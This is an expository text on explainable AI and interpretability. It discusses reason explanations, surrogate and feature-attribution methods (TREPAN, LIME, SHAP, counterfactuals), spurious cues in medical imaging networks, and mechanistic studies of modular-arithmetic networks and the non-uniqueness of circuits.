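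### Whether a model has reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish the reasons that justify an act from motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone did it. If a doctor refers a patient with meningitis only to get her out of the waiting room, the meningitis justifies the referral but is not the doctor's reason for it.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, John Zerilli defends explaining automated decisions the way people explain human ones. Courts and companies justify what they do by citing beliefs and desires. For example, a judge might have given a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. It need not be complete or match how the system calculates. He relies on Dennett's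 "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. Taking this stance would be pointless for an alarm clock, but it makes a chess computer's moves much easier to predict.

For the clinic's network, such an explanation might be that it believed the girl had a stiff neck and was drowsy, and wanted to catch dangerous infections. Researchers could test for something corresponding to the belief, but the person giving the explanation supplies the aim. A network that merely reproduced the doctors' past referrals would behave the same way, so the clinic network's behaviour cannot show that it had that aim.

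Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software that ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants for a job. If the software decides alone, perhaps nobody is responsible for rejecting her. If Herbert decides on its recommendation, he needs to know what lies behind it before anyone can properly hold him responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that an explanation in terms of reasons suits this purpose best, especially when he and the software disagree. Herbert could then weigh "she has no experience of managing people" against what he knows about April. This statement helps him only if it is a reason for him and describes what the ranking depended on, but the software need not have a reason of its own.

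Zerilli and Baum and colleagues hold that methods for explaining black-box models show a model's own reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that this idea fails on both main accounts of such reasons. On one account, a motivating reason is a causal or dispositional state of the agent. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the act, and it is unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to that. On the other account, giving someone's reason means showing the decision in a positive light from their perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can accurately answer questions about why they thought the decision was right. Graff thinks black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He prefers to call the results causal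 explanations, because talk of reasons could lead people to rely on a model too much.

This seems right about the clinic's network, which has nothing that corresponds to a doctor's explanation of why a stiff neck counts in favour of referral. But Zerilli is mostly asking what people need to know to judge a decision. The girl's doctor can judge the referral once she knows which signs it depended on, because she can supply the medical reasoning herself.

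Defenders of such explanations often add that human decisions are just as opaque, since nobody expects judges to have their brains scanned. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison, partly because a clinician who tells colleagues that she refers patients for stiff necks has a motive to do so next time, whereas a network gains no such motive from a report that someone else produces about it.

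### What would show that a system represents a reason

Some researchers use the word "reason" for something they can measure. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) computes a "reason vector" for each unit in a network, and reports that intervening on a unit according to its vector changes the output as expected. This is evidence that a unit's activity counts towards an answer, as the stiff-neck-and-drowsiness unit counts towards referral, but it doesn't show that anything in the network represents why those signs should count.

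The system that reads pharmacology pages allows a stricter test. Suppose researchers find a state that seems to represent why children should not have tetracycline, and switch it from "stains teeth by binding to calcium" to "damages children's livers" without changing anything else. If the system uses that state as a reason, its advice should change in some cases and not in others:

| Proposed treatment for a six-year-old | If the danger is to teeth | If the danger is to the liver |
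|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline for a minor infection | advise against | advise against |
| A variant that no longer binds to calcium but is otherwise the same | no objection | advise against |
| An unrelated drug that binds to calcium in growing teeth | advise against | no objection |

The difference doesn't show in ordinary prescriptions, because the advice about tetracycline is the same either way. The drugs in the other two rows must be new to the system, because otherwise it could have memorised the right advice for each. The system should also respond to evidence. If it reads a convincing study that found no staining, and has no other objection to the drug, it should stop advising against it. These tests apply Cummins's two conditions (use as a premise and openness to evidence) to the reason instead of the rule. MYCIN's rule and the tree learned from prescriptions would fail them, since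 neither has a state to switch.

A language model trained on a great deal of pharmacology might well pass some of these tests. What it writes about its own reasons is a separate matter. But passing would not show that the reason produced any particular answer. A doctor may know all about calcium and teeth and still refuse a prescription out of habit. To find out whether the reason produced the model's answer in a given case, researchers would have to make the switch while the model was working on that case.

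## How people build explanations from inputs and outputs

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may not have the access needed to change the model's internal states, but its doctors can still give the system real or invented cases and record the answers. Researchers can make post hoc explanations from such records by fitting a simpler model, scoring each feature's effect on the answer, or looking for a small change to a case that would change the answer.

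### A tree that imitates a network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe a program called TREPAN that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. It works like this:

1. TREPAN runs the training records through the network and replaces each recorded answer with the network's answer.
2. It looks for the single test that best separates cases with different answers. If fewer than 1,000 cases have reached that point in the tree, it invents more that fit the earlier tests on the path, and runs them through the network too.
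3. It tries to improve the test by adding conditions, so that a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
4. To decide which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong.
5. It stops when nearly all the cases on each branch have the same answer, or when the tree has 15 tests.

For the clinic's network, TREPAN could start with a test for fever and improve it to "at least two of fever and rash". It would then add the test "at least two of stiff neck and drowsiness", which would complete the tree.

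Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets. On records of 303 heart patients, the tree gave the same diagnosis as the network for 94.1% of the patients held back for testing. On the other datasets, agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The heart tree made the correct diagnosis for 81.8% of patients, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard program learned directly from the records. Because TREPAN imitates a network, it can always get more cases to learn from, while an ordinary tree-learning program has to choose its lowest tests using only the few records that reach them.

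Some of the invented cases may be impossible, because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately. It could invent a patient who is pregnant and male, and the tree might then use some of its tests to imitate the network's answers about such patients. TREPAN would also build the same tree for the clinic's four-unit network, which gives the same answers but never checks for a complete pair of signs. The tree is behaviourally faithful to that network but doesn't describe its steps.

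### Imitating a network near one case

A small tree may imitate a large network badly overall, but a simple model can still do well on cases that resemble one particular patient or image. This is the idea behind LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, set out its steps for an image:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels.
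2. Make many copies of the image, hide a random selection of segments in each by painting them with their average colour, and record the network's probability for the class of interest.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where d is the number of segments and zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible in copy z and 0 if it is hidden.

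The program chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ k(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the network's probability for a copy and k(z) is the copy's weight. Each wᵢ then serves as a score for how much segment i raised or lowered the probability.

A weighted sum can't represent the clinic's rule, which is why the clinic's network needs a middle layer. The best-fitting weighted sum for all sixteen kinds of patient, counting each kind equally, is −0.31 + 0.375 × (number of signs). It gives 0.44 both to a child with a stiff neck and drowsiness, whom the clinic refers, and to a child with a fever and a stiff neck, whom it does not. Using a score above 0.5 as the cutoff would refer every child with at least three signs, just as the shortcut network does.

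Sokol and Flach found a similar problem with a photograph of a dog. The network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%, and LIME's top two segments scored 0.41 and 0.33. With only the top segment visible, the probability was 77%. Uncovering the second segment raised the probability to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points rather than the 33 that its score would imply.

The result also depends on how researchers hide a segment. When Sokol and Flach painted the hidden segments black instead of their average colour, the probability of "Eskimo dog" with only the top segment visible fell from 77% to 9%. LIME's creators had suggested that the snow in the photograph's background was important. Sokol and Flach doubt this, because a patch of snow painted in its average colour still looks like snow.

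Their own method, LIMEtree, fits a small tree rather than a weighted sum to the copies, so it can represent combinations of segments. In tests on 100 images, its average error for the network's top class was about 0.007, compared with 0.034 for LIME. They also describe a version that replaces the tree's estimate at each ending with the network's actual output for the copy there that has the fewest hidden segments. This makes explanations about those copies exactly right but raises the average error over all copies to about 0.014.

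The tree needs a separate ending for each copy to be right about all of them, which means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings for an image with ten segments. Sokol and Flach think this is acceptable because users can ask such a tree short questions without looking at all of it. But a tree with an ending for every copy is just a table of the network's answers, so the explanation would have to come from someone who noticed a pattern in them.

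### Shapley values for the clinic's patient

Another way to score features comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together, and SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies it to a model's inputs.

Take the girl with a fever, no rash, a stiff neck and drowsiness. Count a referral as 1 and no referral as 0, and choose as a baseline a patient with none of the four signs. Now change the baseline patient's record into the girl's, one sign at a time, and credit each sign with any change in the answer when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order, so average it over all 24 possible orders. The Shapley value of sign i is

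φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

The sum covers every set T of signs that does not include i. There are n signs in total, and |T| is the number in T. We write v(T) for the model's answer when the signs in T have the girl's values and the others have the baseline values.

Adding "stiff neck" to a set changes the answer only if the set already contains "drowsy". Four sets include drowsiness but not a stiff neck. The set with drowsiness alone has a weight of 1/12, the two sets that add either fever or rash also have 1/12 each, and the set that adds both has 1/4. The weights add up to 1/2, so the stiff neck scores 0.5. Drowsiness also scores 0.5, while the fever and the absence of a rash score 0. This agrees with her sufficient reason.

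SHAP usually compares a case with the average output instead. If the baseline is the average over all sixteen kinds of patient, v(T) becomes the share of referrals among patients who match the girl on the signs in T, and her scores change:

| Girl's sign | Baseline: no signs | Baseline: average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 0.07 |
| No rash | 0 | −0.14 |
| Stiff neck | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Drowsy | 0.5 | 0.32 |
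| Total | 1 | 0.56 |

The total is always the difference between the girl's answer and the baseline's. The fever now gets some credit because a fever makes referral more likely for a patient whose other signs are unknown. But the girl's other signs are known, and bringing down her fever would not change her referral. Both columns are correct answers to different contrastive questions. Parents who see only a bar chart of the scores may not know which question was asked.

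The scores also do not show how the signs combine. When a patient with all four signs is compared with a baseline of no signs, each sign scores 0.25. The scores would be the same if the clinic referred anyone with at least one sign, anyone with at least three, or only patients with all four. If the rash turned out to be pen marks, the referral would stand under the clinic's actual rule but not under a rule that required all four signs. The parents could not tell from the scores whether it would stand.

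### Counterfactuals and the generalisations behind them

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the answer. To find one, a program searches the cases where f(x′) ≠ f(x) for the x′ closest to the actual case x. The girl's case has two such explanations, because removing either the stiff neck or the drowsiness would have stopped the model from referring her. Van der Velden (2023), in *Explainable AI*, gives the example of a program that shows how a chest X-ray with fluid around the lungs would have to look for a classifier not to detect the fluid.

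One answer can have many counterfactuals. For a patient with all four signs, removing one sign from each pair would cancel the referral, and there are four ways to do that. Whoever decides which to report may have an interest in the choice. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, held her job for longer and asked for less money. The bank doesn't mention that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man.

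Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a generalisation. In one of his examples, a network labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labels it correctly if the shovel is red or blue. "It would have been right if the shovel had been blue" is true but puzzling. It becomes useful once someone guesses that the network tends to label mostly yellow pictures as bananas, because they can then predict how it will label other pictures. Buijsman makes a similar point about heat maps, which show where the important pixels are but not how they affect the answer.

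On his account, one generalisation is better than another if it lets us correctly answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This often favours abstract terms. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is better than "it pecked because the light was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. But a generalisation can be too abstract. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall suggested the example "it pecked because it met something stimulating", where "something stimulating" means a red light, food, a tickle on the chin or an electric current in the brain. This explanation covers more cases, but most of them have nothing to do with the light. Buijsman therefore follows Thomas Blanchard in preferring explanations that leave out alternatives irrelevant to the actual case.

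For the girl, both considerations favour "she has a stiff neck and is drowsy". It is more abstract than her full record, which also includes her fever and the absence of a rash. "She has a complete pair of signs" is even more abstract, but it also covers the combination of fever and rash, which played no part in her case.

Accuracy also matters to Buijsman, but counting correct answers over all cases can mislead. The rule "the model refers patients with at least three signs" is correct for fourteen of the sixteen kinds of patient, while "the model refers patients with a stiff neck and drowsiness" is correct for thirteen. But the first rule wrongly implies that the girl's referral depends on her fever. The second correctly predicts what would happen if any one of her signs changed, which is what her parents are most likely to ask about.

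### From a suspicion to an explanation

People usually have to guess the generalisation and then test it. They predict the model's answers to new cases, change something to see whether the answers change as expected, and revise the guess if they don't.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places.

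The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would give an AUC of 0.86. If they were right, the network should do worse on images from elsewhere. Its AUC on the Indiana images was 0.82.

That drop alone was weak evidence, since Indiana's patients or equipment might have been harder for any network. So the researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from NIH and Mount Sinai. When it was equally common at both, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the network improved on images from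 those two but did worse in Indiana.

Together these results are good evidence that networks use signs of the hospital when the hospital helps predict the disease. The results mainly explain why a network learned its rule. To explain its answer to a particular image, researchers also need to know which marks it responds to, which they can find out by changing the image. DeGrave and colleagues did this in their COVID-19 study by swapping the side markers between X-rays.

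*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases. Some networks that seemed to detect a collapsed lung relied on the chest drains that doctors use to treat it. Some mammography networks learned features of images from one manufacturer's machines and did worse on images from others. The same generalisation covers all of these networks. If an irrelevant feature goes with the right answer in the training data, using it can be the easiest way to reduce errors. Buijsman thinks this kind of breadth makes an explanation better. The researchers also learned from the generalisation what to change, which they would not have learned from a heat map of a single X-ray.

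A heat map might not even have raised the suspicion that the model was using a spurious cue. A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal such cues, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the study although they defend these explanations. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each image came from and how common pneumonia was there, information that no explanation method could have given them.

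### Whether the methods track the model

An explanation of a network should change if the network changes enough. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this for saliency maps, the heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and made new maps at each stage. Durak and colleagues report that several widely used methods kept producing similar maps even as the network lost everything it had learned. Those maps mostly followed edges and textures, so a doctor might have found them convincing because they could still trace the outline of a tumour.

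A method's maps could change whenever the weights change, and so pass this test, yet still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

Explanations can also change when the model stays the same. LIME hides segments at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different scores. Fixing the random numbers makes the scores repeat, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, since another choice of numbers would have been just as good. Exact Shapley values do not vary this way. The clinic's four signs form only sixteen sets to check, but 100 features form about 10³⁰, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs of SHAP could then give a loan applicant different lists of important features.

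Different methods can also disagree. Some disagreements are harmless because the methods define importance differently, as the two baselines for the girl did. Durak and colleagues are more worried when one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image. They advise radiologists not to pick whichever map matches their own opinion, since that would defeat the purpose of checking.

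Radiologists can test a heat map by checking whether it highlights the disease. Durak and colleagues report a mammography study that tested whether the hottest point on each map fell inside the lesion area that experts had marked. Three popular methods scored 0.41, 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These scores are low, but it is hard to tell why. If a network relies on a side marker, an accurate map should highlight the marker and would score zero. Durak and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed. The mammography test measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers can remove the highlighted parts of an image and check whether the network's confidence falls. But they have to fill the gap with something, and their choice can greatly affect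 the result, as in the example of the dog photograph.

Few radiology researchers have run formal tests of either kind. Of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between January 2016 and January 2021, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality. In 2023, van der Velden reported that none of sixteen visual methods evaluated met all five criteria, which included truthfulness and clinical relevance. Durak and colleagues still found no agreed standard in 2026, so hospitals have no reliable way to compare two products whose makers say they explain their answers.

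### Whether a false surrogate can explain

Even a method that passes such tests will usually be wrong about the model in some cases, which is Rudin's objection to imitations. TREPAN's tree gave a different prediction from the network for nearly 6% of the heart patients, so it is false as a description of the network's behaviour.

Scientists often explain things with false models. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as points that do not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and do attract each other, but the law still helps explain why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. Will Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that post hoc methods can give genuine understanding in the same way, as idealised models of the systems they explain. The philosopher Andrés Páez, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, similarly writes that models and idealisations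 contribute to scientific understanding "despite being literally false representations of their objects".

This is a good answer to the claim that a false surrogate can never explain anything, but it does not show that any particular surrogate does. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, and why the size of the molecules hardly matters in a tyre. A doctor using a surrogate tree usually lacks comparable knowledge about the tree. Its 94% agreement with the model is an average, and the errors could be concentrated among patients like the one being treated.

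If the doctor can still run the network, she can check the sign-counting rule against it, but she needs to do more than compare their answers for her patient. The rule gives the right answer for the girl, who has three signs, but it is wrong about what her referral depends on. The doctor would find this mistake by deleting the fever from the record and running the network again, because the network would still refer the girl. A surrogate's errors therefore matter most when they concern changes that someone might ask about, and a surrogate that is wrong about cases unlike the girl's can still explain hers.

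Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations mainly by pointing to what people can do with them. They cite a study in which such explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input, and they count this as some causal understanding of the model.

They also want doctors to be able to justify decisions using post hoc explanations as evidence, together with information about how the developers built and tested the system. They admit a difficulty, which they illustrate with a manager who rejects a proposal, saying there is no money for it. That is true, so the justification is good. But the manager's actual reason is that the change would affect their own job, and they would still say no if the money arrived. The colleague who made the proposal might waste months raising funds. A rejected loan applicant is in the same position if the bank's explanation cites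 her income but the model would have rejected her at any income.

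## How people read mechanisms inside a network, and whether only one reading fits

Researchers with access to a network's weights can try to describe the steps that lead to its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that each network has only one ideal description of this kind, which they call its ur-explanation. If they are right, careful researchers who study the same network should reach compatible accounts of it.

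### From features to a tested algorithm

Take the larger clinic network, which reads doctors' notes. A search for its mechanism could go like this:

1. Find features. Researchers look for patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a stiff neck. They may collect the notes that activate a unit most strongly and see what those notes have in common.
2. Trace the connections. They replace or switch off parts of the network to find out which ones carry information from those features to the answer. The parts they keep form a circuit.
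3. Propose an algorithm. They might guess that the circuit refers a patient if it has detected both a stiff neck and drowsiness.
4. Intervene. They change values in the circuit and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using this method commits researchers to a theory of how networks store information. If a network stores something in another way, the method may miss it.

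There are also too many circuits to try them all. Even 100 connections have about 10³⁰ subsets, so researchers usually test parts one at a time. This can miss a part that has a backup, because switching off either one alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues used this kind of search to find a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

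Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order of work "where-then-what", because researchers locate a circuit before they interpret it. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that could carry it out. To test a match, they take the units matched to one step of the algorithm and copy their values from one patient's run into another's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and a perfect match scores 1.

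### A network that adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, three hours after ten is one, because we subtract 12 when a sum goes past 12. The network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. It was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It had one layer of attention, a step that combines information from different places in the input.

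The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those sums right but most others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Let p be the number of hours, and let k be the number of times the numbers go round the circle as they count from 0 to p. With w = 2πk/p, the steps are:

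1. Turn a and b into waves: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine the waves into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores for several values of k and choose the candidate with the highest total.

Take 3 + 5 on a clock with seven hours, with k = 1. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 combines them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1 on the circle. The method never calculates 8 and then subtracts 7. Step 3 gives the correct answer, 1, the highest possible score, and other values of k do the same:

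| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.38. On a clock with 113 hours the lead would be only about 0.0015, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. Adding more waves solves this because their peaks line up only at the right answer. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

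### The evidence for the waves

Nanda and colleagues began by looking for periodic patterns in the network's weights. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the numbers the network had learned for its inputs, and its later steps used five of those. A formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores (113 candidate answers for each of 12,769 sums). In the middle layer, a simple formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 units.

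The researchers then replaced the values of those 433 units with the formula's values. The error rose by only 3%, and the network still solved every sum it had solved before. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered the error by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten signals (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the middle layer passes on, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

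This is unusually good evidence because the formula is short, could easily have failed these tests, and can replace much of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches a network's steps as well as its answers. They add that some other published explanations noticeably change a network's performance when researchers replace part of the network with them.

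The formula also helped explain why the network succeeded so suddenly. The waves started to form after about 1,400 rounds of training, long before the network could do new sums. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does these sums with images.

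### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks trained on the same sums often add on a clock face by a method other than the rotation described above. They call rotation the Clock and the other method the Pizza.

The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Its score for a candidate is

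|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On the clock with seven hours and k = 1, the two methods score the right answer like this for four sums that all come to 1:

| Sum | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both methods give 1 every time, but the Pizza does so by a smaller margin when the numbers are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock it fails completely for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

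Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart in networks that add on a clock with 59 hours. In a network with constant attention, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even when the network is not using that algorithm.

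When researchers gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock quite sharply, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may combine the two, and others run several imperfect Pizzas at once. One such network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle but 91.4% with three. Only about 34% of the trained one-layer transformers used circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those methods unexplained.

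These results are consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has one ur-explanation, since different networks can have different ones. The researchers could tell the Clock from the Pizza by looking inside the networks, as an engineer could tell the clinic's original network from its four-unit one. But nobody can infer a network's method from its task, training data and correct answers alone.

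### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues tested the claim about a single network more directly. They trained a network on "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two middle layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every circuit.

The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the units' values. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 ways to locate them that had a perfect score for swaps.

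Backup units can produce many working circuits. Suppose the clinic's small network had two copies of the fever-and-rash unit and two of the stiff-neck-and-drowsiness unit. Any circuit with at least one copy of each would get all sixteen answers right, and there would be nine such circuits. Each would be enough even though the others are present, just as either of the two sufficient reasons is enough for a patient with all four signs.

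Researchers can interpret the same unit differently because they choose which of its values count as "on". For example, suppose a unit adds one for fever and one for rash, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts values above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the unit detects fever or rash, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it detects both together. Either choice is defensible if the later steps fit it.

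The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the middle layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. This gives some reason to hope that large networks trained on many tasks are less ambiguous. However, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

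### Several circuits in language models

Researchers have found similar variety in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuits that have almost no parts in common but can each perform the same task faithfully. If an engineer removed one of these circuits to stop a model from performing the task, the model might still be able to perform it.

Searching for circuits can make a model look more divided than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found different circuits when the inputs varied. These circuits were interchangeable, so the paper calls their apparent specialisation for each kind of input "phantom specialization".

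A model may sometimes use different mechanisms for examples that people would group as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of a single task. The circuits had few connections in common, and a circuit for one variant could do badly on another, which would not happen if the circuits were interchangeable. Low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms until researchers test each circuit on the other's examples.

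*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures how often more than one reading fits. In models from three families answering ordinary questions, it tests every subset of a small group of units that an explanation would name. Alternative readings were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, it may be reasonable to hope for a single reading for some answers but not for others.

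Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that a model with two working circuits still has one ur-explanation, which includes both circuits and how the model combines them. This is a good reply to the evidence from backups, but it means that finding a working circuit is not the same as finding the explanation.

### Maps that do the network's work

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a map from the network's numbers to the algorithm's steps. For example, a value above 0.5 in one unit might mean "stiff neck and drowsy". Under causal abstraction, the theory behind these comparisons, an algorithm matches a network if interventions on the two have corresponding effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the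 map can be.

The basic problem is that a complicated map can itself do the computation that researchers mean to attribute to the network. Suppose a layer has a different set of values for each of the sixteen kinds of patient. The map could then be a table with sixteen rows. Beside each set of values, researchers could write anything an algorithm would have worked out about that patient, such as whether the number of signs is odd. The network might never use that fact, but the table would make it look as if it did. To intervene, the researchers could look up values that have the right entry beside them and lead to the right answer, then put those values into the network.

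This trick would not work on the clinic's four-unit network, because all seven kinds of patient that it refers produce the same four 1s. Units in trained networks rarely have such exact values, and even tiny differences between patients would be enough for a table to tell them apart.

One remedy is to restrict how complex the maps can be. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which add up weighted values, because they believe that networks store features linearly. A simple map can compute much less on its own, so a match is better evidence about the network. But Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction does not require linear maps. The restriction relies on a further assumption about how networks store information. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a more accurate match.

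Looking for only one kind of wave can also hide a mechanism. Researchers studied networks that do modular multiplication, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They looked for the waves that explain addition and found a jumble of frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a much less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that explaining multiplication requires different waves.

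On a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. A network that puts the numbers in this order can multiply them by adding their places in the list. For example, 3 is first and 5 is fifth, so their product is the sixth number, 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 15 is 1 more than 14. When researchers analyse the network with waves that suit this order, only a few frequencies matter, as in addition. The network already had a short explanation, which supports the Explanatory View, but researchers needed the right mathematics to see it.

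### Matching every layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, explanatory faithfulness at every layer, is stricter than the tests Méloux and colleagues used. A circuit that leaves out a working copy fails their standard. So does reading a unit with the values 0, 1 and 2 as a plain "or" or "and", since either reading treats two of the three values as the same. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and show that anything it leaves out has no effect.

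If researchers insist on a perfect match, they get something close to the full trace of a run, which is unique but which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a poor explanation. A shorter account must approximate or omit something, so several accounts may match equally well. For example, Nanda and colleagues' formula leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 units in the middle layer do not fit a single frequency well.

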